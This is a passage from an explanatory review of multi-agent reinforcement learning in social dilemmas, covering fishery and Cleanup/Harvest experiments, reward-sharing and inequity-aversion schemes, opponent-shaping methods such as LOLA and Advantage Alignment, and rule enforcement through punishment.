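3. From then on they show restraint after mutual restraint as well. The estimate for this choice climbs towards 150, and they have no reason to switch back.

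If the table's value for restraint after mutual greed had been 90, the agents would never have tried it. Bertrand and colleagues show that the result still holds with high probability when agents explore a little and learn in small steps. In their experiments, an exploration rate of 0.2 was too high for any cooperation.

This proof relies heavily on the agents sharing a table. When one agent switches to restraint, so does the other, and both get 30 instead of 20. An independent learner that switched alone would get 14. Self-play therefore removes the loss from switching alone, which is what makes cooperation hard to reach, and Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. They add that separate learners in earlier simulations still cooperated most of the time, though they kept moving between strategies.

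Random variation can help separate learners to leave defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives conditions under which cooperation is stable, meaning that learners close to it return to it. Constant defection is also stable, so meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that learners will reach cooperation. But an agent that updates from only a few interactions sometimes gets an unrepresentative sample, which can push it out of defection. In a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, agents that started by defecting moved to cooperation faster when they learned from smaller batches of interactions.

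According to the same paper, not every cooperative result is a success of this kind. Q-learners without memory can cooperate most of the time in a game with no cooperative equilibrium if they start with high value estimates and explore too little to correct them. With the fishery's ratio of cost to benefit, this can happen in a two-player game at any exploration rate below about 0.39, but more exploration eliminates the effect.

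Wolfe and Plotkin found a way for policy-gradient learners to reach lasting cooperation without a shared table. Each of their agents has two probabilities, one for cooperating after the co-player cooperated and one for cooperating after it defected. The difference between them, r, measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. An extra act of cooperation takes c from the agent's reward and returns b × r on average, so it raises the agent's reward only against co-players whose r is above c/b. Cooperation can therefore arise without opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how it changes its co-players' learning, if the co-players already reciprocate.

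They simulated 2,500 agents that all played one another, with c half as large as b and random starting policies. At the start, agents were on average as likely to cooperate after a defection as after cooperation, so defecting earned more than cooperating and forgiveness collapsed. When all the agents learned at the same rate, their reciprocity declined too, until everyone defected. When learning rates varied around the same average, some slow learners still reciprocated strongly after forgiveness had collapsed. Cooperating with them earned more than defecting, so other agents moved back towards reciprocity, and the population ended close to generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and, with these payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. The agents earned nearly as much as if everyone had always cooperated.

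All the agents were selfish and short-sighted throughout. The slow learners took longer to abandon a habit that turned out to be useful, but they were no more willing to cooperate than the rest. After random disturbances, populations with varied learning rates recovered in all 500 simulations, while populations with equal rates never recovered.

Two features limit how far this result applies to five agents around a lake. First, Wolfe and Plotkin's agents know exactly which change would raise their payoff against the whole population, while an independent learner has to estimate it from its own catches. Second, the result depends on group size. With 1,000 agents, the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined the outcome, but groups of ten with the same settings could reach either outcome.

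## Changing the reward: shared payoffs, guilt, envy and concern for others

The learners described so far received a reward only for their own fish, apples or profits. A designer who wants restraint can add a social preference to the reward, a term that depends on how the other agents fare, and the agent still maximises the total.

### Three changes to the fishery

In the two-round fishery, an agent that switches from greed to restraint loses 6 fish, and each of its four neighbours gains 4. The simplest social preference adds the others' returns to the agent's own, multiplied by a weight w:

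reward = own return + w × (sum of the others' returns)

Switching to restraint now changes the agent's reward by −6 + 16w. This is positive when w is above 0.375, meaning that a neighbour's fish counts for more than three-eighths as much as the agent's own. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the others do.

Inequity aversion works differently, because it penalises gaps between agents. Hughes and colleagues take the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For N agents with returns r₁ to r_N, the reward of agent i is

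Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents j. The weight α sets the penalty for having less than others, and β the penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues informally call the two penalties envy and guilt. The names describe terms in a formula and imply nothing about feelings.

If all five agents show restraint, each gets 30 fish and there is no penalty. An agent that turns greedy gets 36, which is 10 more than each neighbour, so guilt reduces its reward to 36 − 10β. When β is above 0.6, that is less than 30, and universal restraint becomes an equilibrium. Universal greed also remains an equilibrium. The first agent to show restraint among greedy neighbours gets 14 fish while they get 24, and guilt doesn't change the reward of an agent that is behind. Envy lowers that agent's reward further, to 14 − 10α.

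The table shows how much an agent's reward changes when it chooses restraint over greed.

| Restrained neighbours | Own return only | Weight of 0.5 on others' total | Guilt of 0.9, no envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | +2 | −6 |
| 1 | −6 | +2 | −3.75 |
| 2 | −6 | +2 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −6 | +2 | +0.75 |
| 4 | −6 | +2 | +3 |

When the reward includes guilt, an agent does better by showing restraint only if enough of its neighbours already do. This makes the fishery a kind of Stag Hunt, so the outcome depends on how the agents behave when learning starts.

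A designer can also give every agent an equal share of the group's total catch. When one agent switches to restraint, the total rises by 10 fish and each share by 2, so restraint is again the best choice whatever the others do. This removes the dilemma in theory, but it makes learning harder.

### Why a fully shared reward is hard to learn from

Suppose an agent's four neighbours choose between restraint and greed at random. If the agent's reward is its own catch, its choice changes that reward by 6, while the neighbours' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of 4. If the reward is instead a fifth of the total catch, both figures are 2.

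The difference grows with group size. With 101 agents around a proportionally larger lake, an agent's choice changes its own return by 9.8 fish, against a standard deviation of about 1. The same choice changes a shared reward by only 0.1, against a standard deviation of 0.5, so an agent learning from the shared reward would need many more episodes to learn that restraint helps.

Credit assignment means working out which agent's actions produced a reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that when agents can't tell how much they contributed to a joint reward, some may become complacent, a problem called the lazy agent problem. In a game like Cleanup, an idle agent gets its share of the apples as long as someone else cleans.

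*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that sharing rewards can also help with credit assignment. In a small game, visiting one location earns nothing but makes a reward available at another. A single Q-learner earned 25 per cent of the best possible reward, because it never learned the value of the first location. Two agents that shared their rewards earned 67 per cent. When one visited the first location, the other could be collecting at the second, so the visit was followed immediately by a shared reward.

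In Cleanup, the average reward per agent was highest in teams of two and four. In the team of four, two agents cleaned separate parts of the river while the other two picked apples. In a team of six, three agents became cleaners, but two of them worked on the same stretch and produced few extra apples. The map stayed the same size, so apples per agent would probably have fallen in larger teams anyway. That makes the duplicated cleaning better evidence of a credit problem than the fall in average reward.

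As a compromise, agents can share only part of their rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) shows that enough sharing by all agents always resolves a social dilemma, and calculates the smallest share needed. In the fishery, restraint becomes the best choice once each agent keeps less than 40 per cent of its own return and divides the rest equally among the other four.

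Willis and colleagues estimated this threshold for games on a map. They started with seven selfish PPO agents and gradually reduced the proportion of its own reward that each agent kept. In Commons Harvest, the group's total reward rose from 295 when agents kept 33 per cent to 540 when they kept 29 per cent. A co-player's apple therefore had to count for between 33 and 40 per cent as much as the agent's own. In Clean Up, the range was 40 to 50 per cent. The exact thresholds are uncertain because each setting had only five training runs.

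When the researchers trained new groups without the gradual reduction, groups that shared rewards at the threshold earned more than groups that split them equally in both games. They suggest a stronger individual incentive makes credit assignment easier. But coordination was still poor. In Commons Harvest, agents with a fully shared reward would have earned more if one had used the policy it learned when training alone and the other six had waited in a corner.

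It also matters whether agents actually receive the shared reward or it is used only in training. In one Clean Up group, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Suppose each of its six co-players picks 700, and every agent keeps 25 per cent of what it picks and splits the rest equally among the others. If the apples are actually shared, the cleaner ends with 525 and the others with about 613 each. If the sharing is only a training signal, the cleaner gets none and the others keep 700 each.

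### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

The inequity-aversion formula compares final returns, but on a map agents collect apples at different times. An agent that has just eaten one would be ahead of everybody for a single step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. For each agent j, they keep a running total that fades with time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the agent's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. At each step, agent i receives its ordinary reward minus the guilt and envy penalties, which are calculated from these running totals instead of from returns. Every agent can see all the totals.

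The best weights in the study were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. The guilt weight can be much smaller than the 0.6 needed in the fishery because the penalty applies at every step while the gap lasts. If γλ were 0.95, for example, an agent that collected one apple while its co-players had none would lose 0.05 at the first step and 20 × 0.05 = 1 in total as the apple's effect faded, which is the apple's whole value.

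Hughes and colleagues tested five agents in each of two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Cleanup starts with so much waste that no apples can grow. Cleaning brings no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent does better if another one cleans. In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back at each step depends on how many other apples are within two squares: 5 per cent with three or more, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one, and zero with none. Agents can fine one another in both games.

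Ordinary policy-gradient learners failed to find good group outcomes in either Cleanup or Harvest. In Cleanup, groups did much better when all five agents had the guilt penalty, with two agents consistently clearing large amounts of waste, but envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious and policed the others with fines.

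The difference fits what each game requires. An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because that produces apples for the others. Fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents need to hold back from picking, and a fine discourages picking at the moment it happens. Guilt is a less reliable signal there because the apple layout changes quickly.

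Hughes and colleagues think inequity aversion helps mainly with credit assignment over time. If an overharvesting agent is penalised as it collects apples, it doesn't have to learn that its picking causes a much later loss. When they delayed the penalties to test this, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest.

The test shows that timing matters, but not that fairness has a special role. Agents would find any delayed penalty harder to connect with what they had done. A direct penalty for picking the last apple in a patch might work just as well, although the designer would have to know in advance which behaviour to penalise.

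Envious agents wasted reward on fines in Harvest. Guilt worked in Cleanup only if a large proportion of the group had it, because selfish agents could easily exploit those who did. Guilt has the same weakness in the fishery, where an agent with a guilt weight of 0.9 does better by being greedy when two of its neighbours are greedy.

### Concern for others combined with fairness

A weight on others' returns can increase the total without making it fair, while an aversion to gaps can make returns equal at a low level. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both aims into one formula. For two agents with positive returns, it is

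u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a sets how much the agent's own return counts, and ρ sets how strongly the formula favours equality. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, returns of 16 and 4 score 9, while returns of 10 and 10 score 10. Returns of 20 and 20 score 20, so a larger total still raises the score. The formula uses the returns that follow an action, not past rewards.

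Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They ran each method ten times. On their equality measure, 0 means one agent gets everything.

| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Group reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Fully shared | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
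| Concern and fairness combined | 9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The fully shared reward produced the most one-sided result, with one agent cleaning and the other eating almost all the apples. Under that reward, it makes no difference who eats them. In the normal version of Cleanup, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined term, so part of its advantage depended on cleaning being difficult. The combined term also produced the largest harvest in Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed.

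### Groups with mixed preferences

In most of these experiments, all the agents had the same social preference. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different ones. They represent the division of rewards as an angle, the arctangent of the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own, so equal rewards give 45 degrees. In the fishery, a lone greedy agent with 36 fish, whose neighbours have 26 each, is at about 36 degrees. Each agent has a target angle and receives a penalty for missing it. A target of 0 degrees is selfish, and one of 90 degrees is fully altruistic.

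The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average.

| Targets in the population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
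| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The populations of pure altruists earned a lot in Harvest but divided it very unequally. Some agents had to eat the apples, even though each agent's goal was for the others to have everything. A few agents specialised in eating, while most supported the group.

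The agents with a target of 45 degrees had the opposite problem in Harvest. They shared almost equally, but their total harvest was small. The angle doesn't depend on the size of the total, so agents that get 20 fish each meet the target as well as agents that get 30 each.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, because mixed populations had higher median returns in both games. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study had no population in which every agent had a 75-degree target. The best mixed populations therefore differed from the pure altruists in their average target as well as their diversity. When the average target was 45 degrees in both kinds of population, mixing made little difference. The results do show that a moderate target can produce a better combination of total return and equality than an extreme one.

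### Has an agent rewarded for fairness discovered it?

A sceptic can object that these agents cooperate only because the designer built cooperation into the reward. Hughes and colleagues make this objection to a fully shared reward, which they say "assumes away" the question of how individuals come to be altruistic. The objection also applies to guilt, because if agents lose reward whenever their returns differ, it is unsurprising that their returns become equal.

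Such experiments show that a designer can produce cooperation, which is useful to know, but the objection is right that they don't show agents would reach it by pursuing their own returns. The weight is also part of the design, and researchers usually set it by hand. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) instead fitted a weight to people's reported happiness, but the estimate was not statistically significant and the study used only one training seed.

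Still, agents can learn things that the reward term doesn't specify. The guilt penalty doesn't include waste or harvest size, so the agents in Cleanup had to learn that cleaning would reduce the penalty. Hughes and colleagues left open whether inequity aversion could evolve in learning agents without a designer.

Payments between agents are a better test, because each agent can keep its own return as its goal. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second neural network that decides how much reward to send to the others. Training repeats four steps:

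1. The agents play an episode and send one another payments.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using its reward from the game plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment network to increase its own reward from the game in the new episode, minus the cost of its payments.

The researchers tested this in Escape Room, where an agent earns a reward of 10 by leaving through a door that opens only while enough others pull a lever. An agent that pulls the lever reduces its own reward by 1. Ordinary learners never cooperated. Agents that could send reward as another action sometimes did, but the results varied widely between runs, because a transfer changes the recipient's behaviour only after further learning. With the separate network for sending reward, pairs came close to the best possible total of 9, and groups of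 three came close to 8.

In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their harvest approached that of a pair trained centrally on their joint reward. The agents found this arrangement without being told who should clean or that they should reward cleaning, but they had a lot of help. The designers had built the system for giving rewards and given each agent a way to calculate how a reward would change the other's learning.

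Payments don't guarantee fairness either. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues paired an ordinary learner with an agent that could pay it. The paying agent learned to defect while paying its partner to cooperate.

In larger groups, paying another agent to cooperate can become a public good. A greedy agent in the fishery needs at least 6 fish to make up for switching to restraint, but each of its four neighbours gains only 4 from the switch, so none would pay the full 6 alone. If all four paid 1.5, each would have a net gain of 2.5, but each would do better if the other three paid the full 6 between them. The pairs in Cleanup avoid this problem because each pair has only one possible payer.

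### Payments when rewards change

An incentive that is large enough to make an agent cooperate may become too small if rewards change. If every fish became worth ten times as much, a greedy agent would need an incentive of 60 instead of 6. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* proposes a method called DRIVE, which bases incentives on differences between agents' rewards. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and both adjust their rewards by the difference.

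In a two-player game with the fishery's four payoffs, a greedy agent gets 36 and reports it to a restrained partner whose average is 14. The difference is −22, so the method swaps their payoffs, leaving the greedy agent with 14 and the restrained one with 36. Restraint now earns more than greed whatever the partner does: 30 rather than 14 against a restrained partner, and 36 rather than 20 against a greedy one. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change these comparisons.

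The study compared several methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two coin-collecting games and a twelve-agent Harvest, with 20 runs each. When rewards grew steadily, faded or rose in steps during training, cooperation under DRIVE hardly changed. When rewards rose and fell, cooperation dipped briefly as they neared zero, then recovered. Fixed payments worked well with constant rewards but failed in most cases when rewards changed. The learned payments of Yang and colleagues remained effective in the four-agent coin game but became less effective in the other games.

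Inequity aversion also did badly, but the comparison is weak evidence about how it copes with change, because the researchers used the weights from the 2018 study. In their payoff table, mutual cooperation gives a reward of −1 and exploiting a cooperator gives 0. A guilt weight of 0.05 lowers the reward for exploitation only to −0.15. The weight would have to exceed one-third to make exploitation less rewarding than mutual cooperation. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number would not change that threshold, just as it would not change the fishery's threshold of 0.6.

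DRIVE's main weakness is that it depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. Suppose two restrained agents each average 30 fish, and one replies as if its average were 20. The formula then takes 10 from the honest agent and gives 10 to the liar. The paper acknowledges that false replies can impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Most of these methods also require agents to see one another's rewards. That is easy in a simulation, but two companies have no reason to publish their robots' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues replaced the true rewards with estimates. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the model to what another agent observes and does. This estimates what it would have earned in the other's place, and the agent uses that estimate in an ordinary social preference.

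In a five-agent Escape Room, where three agents must pull the lever at the same time, the best possible total reward is 17. Ordinary PPO agents never learned to pull it. Agents using estimated rewards reached 17 with two of the three social preferences tested.

The Clean Up results show that the group's total is not enough to judge a method. When five agents could see one another's true rewards and gained from the others' success, they collected 1,530 apples, the most of any method. But the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. With estimated rewards and inequity aversion, the total was about 12 per cent lower, but each agent got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

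Inequity aversion worked better here with estimated rewards than with true ones. An estimate can't contain more information about a reward than the reward itself, so the improvement probably came from the fact that agents using estimates also predicted what a co-player would earn later. Without that prediction, a cleaner looks badly off compared with a co-player that has just picked an apple, even though cleaning will soon give the cleaner more apples to eat. Agents that saw true rewards and had a strong guilt penalty stopped eating altogether.

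When agents could see only the area around them, the same prediction caused cooperation under inequity aversion to collapse. The agents estimated rewards as accurately as before but misjudged how well placed the others were. Agents that simply gained from others' success kept cooperating when the estimates influenced their policy updates directly instead of being added to their rewards.

Fairness over repeated episodes was harder to achieve. In Escape Room, in all the groups that learned to escape, the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues then gave agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes. This spread the penalty among the agents, but the group's total reward was only about a quarter of the best possible, because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was.

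With this method, agents don't need to see each other's rewards, but during training each agent still receives everything the others observe and do. Companies that keep their robots' rewards private would probably keep that data private too. The reward estimates also assume that agents value the same things. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the groups still cooperated and shared the apples about equally. The two agents therefore ended with about twice the return of the others, even when agents had access to the true rewards.

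## How other agents change what is learned

An agent that maximises only its own return can learn to cooperate if its co-players make cooperation the better choice. A designer can therefore change what an agent learns by changing the other agents instead of its reward. For example, the co-players might return favours or anticipate how the agent will learn. What the agent learns also depends on whether agents can punish one another and which agents they meet.

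### Why reciprocity pays

An agent reciprocates if its cooperation depends on how others have behaved. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* lists forms that include direct reciprocity, where an agent responds to how a co-player treated it, and indirect reciprocity, where it responds to how the co-player treated others.

The best-known form of direct reciprocity is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Son and colleagues compare three ways of playing against it. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 0.2 if both cooperate and −0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0.3 and the other gets −0.3.

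| Policy against tit-for-tat | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 0.25 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Always defect | −19.5 | 0.25 |

Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects gets 0.1 more than it would by cooperating in the first round, but 0.4 less in every later round, because tit-for-tat then defects too. With these payoffs, a selfish agent does best to cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.2.

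Reciprocity can also undermine itself. A learner that meets only reciprocating partners may come to cooperate unconditionally, and Son and colleagues point out that defection is always the best reply to an unconditional cooperator. A group stays cooperative only while enough of its members would still retaliate against defectors.

Learners also have to become reciprocators in the first place, and an independent learner overlooks how its own behaviour affects what the others learn.

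### Anticipating what a co-player will learn

Opponent shaping takes that effect into account. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA, for agents that each keep their own reward.

Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. An independent policy-gradient learner changes θ¹ in the direction that raises V¹ while θ² stays fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is about to take one such learning step, of size η, and raises the return it expects after that step. With one parameter each, and for small steps, agent 1 follows the slope

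∂V¹/∂θ¹ + η × ∂V¹/∂θ² × ∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ²

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's parameter changes, multiplied by how much agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Agent 2 moves first and cooperates with probability p. If it does, agent 1 cooperates in return with probability r; otherwise agent 1 does nothing. The expected returns are V¹ = p(3 − r) for agent 1 and V² = p(3r − 1) for agent 2.

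Suppose p is 0.5 and r is 0.2. Returning favours lowers V¹, whose slope with respect to r is −0.5, so agent 1 lowers r if it learns independently. Agent 2 currently loses by cooperating, because 3r − 1 is −0.4, so it lowers p. Both agents therefore move towards doing nothing for each other.

A LOLA agent adds the second term. Agent 1 gains 2.8 for each unit of p, and each unit of r adds 3 to the slope that agent 2 follows. If agent 2's learning rate η is 0.1, the added term is 0.1 × 2.8 × 3 = 0.84, which changes agent 1's slope from −0.5 to +0.34. Agent 1 now returns more favours, and once r passes one-third, agent 2 earns more by cooperating than by not cooperating. This result depends on agent 2 learning quickly enough. If it learned half as fast, the added term would be only 0.42, which is too small to offset the −0.5, and agent 1 would still lower r.

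Foerster and colleagues tested the method in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, the probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81.0 per cent for pairs of LOLA agents and 20.8 per cent for pairs of independent learners. They also compared the average rewards of mixed and matched pairs:

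| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA with an independent learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent does better by switching to LOLA whichever method its co-player uses, so selfish agents have a reason to adopt it. An independent learner paired with a LOLA agent also earned more than it would have with another independent learner, though less than the LOLA agent shaping it.

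These results used exact gradients and gave each agent access to the other's parameters, which a competitor would normally keep private. In a harder game, a red agent and a blue agent collect coloured coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

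The assumption about the co-player is also wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as an ordinary learner even though the other is trying to shape it in return. *COLA* (2022) relates this inconsistency to another problem, which is that LOLA can push agents away from a pair of policies that neither would otherwise change.

### Responding to recent gains and losses

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to shape a co-player, using advantages instead of simulating the co-player's next learning step. An agent's advantage at a given step is the value to it of what the two agents did, minus the value it expected in that state, so a positive advantage means things went better than expected.

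The method assumes that a co-player is more likely to take an action when it expects more value from that action. If the co-player does something that benefits the agent, the agent can encourage it to do so again by then acting in ways that benefit the co-player.

An ordinary policy-gradient agent makes an action more likely if its own advantage A¹ₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces that number with

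A\*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ × (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) × A²ₜ

where the sum runs over earlier steps k, A²ₜ is the co-player's advantage now, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket is a discounted total of how well the agent has recently done.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent is considering a favour that would lower its own payoff by 1 and raise the co-player's by 1.5. The agent's advantage A¹ₜ is then −1, and the co-player's advantage A²ₜ is 1.5.

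- After a recent gain: the agent's advantage one step ago was +2, and earlier advantages were zero. The bracket is 1.8, and the added term is 0.9 × 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.43. The total is +1.43, so the agent becomes more likely to do the favour despite its cost.
- After a recent loss: the agent's advantage one step ago was −2. The added term is −2.43 and the total is −3.43, so the agent becomes less likely to do the favour than an ordinary learner would.

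After the loss, an action that lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the co-player's by 1.5 would score +1.43, so the agent also learns to retaliate even when this lowers its own payoff.

A social preference with a fixed weight on others' returns would favour helping in both cases. In Advantage Alignment, the weight on the co-player's interests changes sign with the agent's recent experience, and the agent's goal is still its own return. The method needs an estimate of the co-player's advantage, which Duque and colleagues obtained by training a value estimate on the co-player's rewards.

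In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents played something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested a negotiation game, where two agents bid for items they value differently. PPO agents bid high for everything and did badly against each other. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together but kept cooperating when a selfish PPO agent exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other, and an agent that always bid high could not exploit them.

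Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update can be written as a similar product of advantages. They also prove that their method leaves agents at a Nash equilibrium if they are already there. This avoids LOLA's problem of disturbing stable policies. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the method can't be relied on to move agents away from it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models.

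### Learning among varied co-players

LOLA and Advantage Alignment both build an assumption about the co-player into the learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning can lead to cooperation without such an assumption if the agents have memory and train with sufficiently varied co-players.

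The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other got −1. Each learning agent used a recurrent neural network that processed the whole history of the game, so it could change its behaviour within an episode even though its parameters stayed fixed until training resumed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

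A learning agent played half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed co-player. The fixed co-player was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to work out which kind of co-player it had using only the co-player's moves.

The researchers tried two learning methods. One was a standard policy-gradient method for independent learners. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours actions with better predicted results. They first trained the network on 200,000 games between random fixed agents. With both methods, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds.

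To explain the result, Weis and colleagues build on work by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues that traced cooperation to attempts at extortion. Extortion here means making cooperation a co-player's best reply while taking most of the benefit. For example, an agent might always defect after its co-player defects, but cooperate only 60 per cent of the time after its co-player cooperates. A co-player that always cooperates then averages 0.2 per round, while the extortioner averages 1.4. The co-player would average about 0 if it always defected, so it does better by cooperating.

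The researchers tested the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed co-players. It learned to identify each co-player during the episode and move towards the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent adapted to whatever treatment it received. With the policy-gradient method, the extortioner's average reward was about 1.25, more than mutual cooperation would have given it. With the predictive method, it was about 0.9.
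3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate more, first within episodes and then through changes to their parameters, and both became more cooperative.
4. In the full mixture, the fixed co-players keep the agents adaptable, which leaves them open to pressure from other learners.

The third stage was less reliable for agents trained with the policy-gradient method. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later went back to defecting.

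Two further experiments each removed part of the set-up, and in both the agents ended in mutual defection. In the first, agents trained only with another learner. In the second, they still met the fixed co-players but received information at the start that identified each one. The second result counts against the simpler explanation that agents cooperate merely because some of the random co-players reward it, since those co-players were still there. An agent that knows whom it faces can learn one way of playing against the fixed co-players and another against learners. It no longer has to adapt to a learner during the episode, so the learner has less scope to influence it.

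This result narrows the older finding that independent learners defect. The policy-gradient agents in the study are independent learners in the usual sense, so whether such learners defect depends partly on whom they train with and whether they can adapt during a game. The evidence comes from a two-player game with two actions, so it doesn't show that the same training would preserve apples or fish shared by a group.

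### Punishing people who break a rule

In a group, reciprocity is harder to direct at a particular agent. In the five-agent fishery, an agent that responds to one greedy neighbour by being greedy itself takes 4 fish from the offender but also 4 from each of the other three. A fine can target only the offender, but agents first have to learn whom to fine and what for.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents in a game with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry normally gives 4 points. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, and at the study's discount factor of 0.99, a loss 100 steps away counts for only 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Both make it hard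 for the agent to learn which kind is poisonous.

Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers trained groups under three sets of rules:

- No rule: punishing always cost both agents points.
- A useful rule: an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who punished it received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.
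- A useful rule and an arbitrary one: eating a particular harmless berry also made an agent change colour and open to punishment.

Each group had 12 learners, eight of which played in each episode. Without a rule, they never learned to avoid the poison. With a rule, they first stopped punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, then became better at punishing offenders, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries.

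Groups with both the useful and the arbitrary rule ate less poison than groups with only the useful one. Later in training they also ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice, since a second rule gives agents more offenders to recognise and punish. The second rule also made enforcement more stable. Some groups with only the useful rule relapsed into punishing innocent agents, while groups with both rules didn't.

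Each correct punishment lost the group 20 points overall, and each mistaken one lost it 55. The arbitrary rule raised the group's total return only in the middle of training. Its benefit tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or slower-acting poison, but didn't increase steadily with any of them.

The experiment shows that selfish agents can learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it. It doesn't show why they would enforce one when doing so lowers their own reward, because the environment supplied both the rules and the reward for enforcing them. Agents in the groups without a rule soon stopped using the beam. The useful rule mainly protected agents from harming themselves, and berries grew back quickly enough that agents competed little for them. In the fishery, by contrast, a rule against greed would protect the neighbours, and someone would have to give up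 reward to enforce it.

### Whom agents meet and what they know about them

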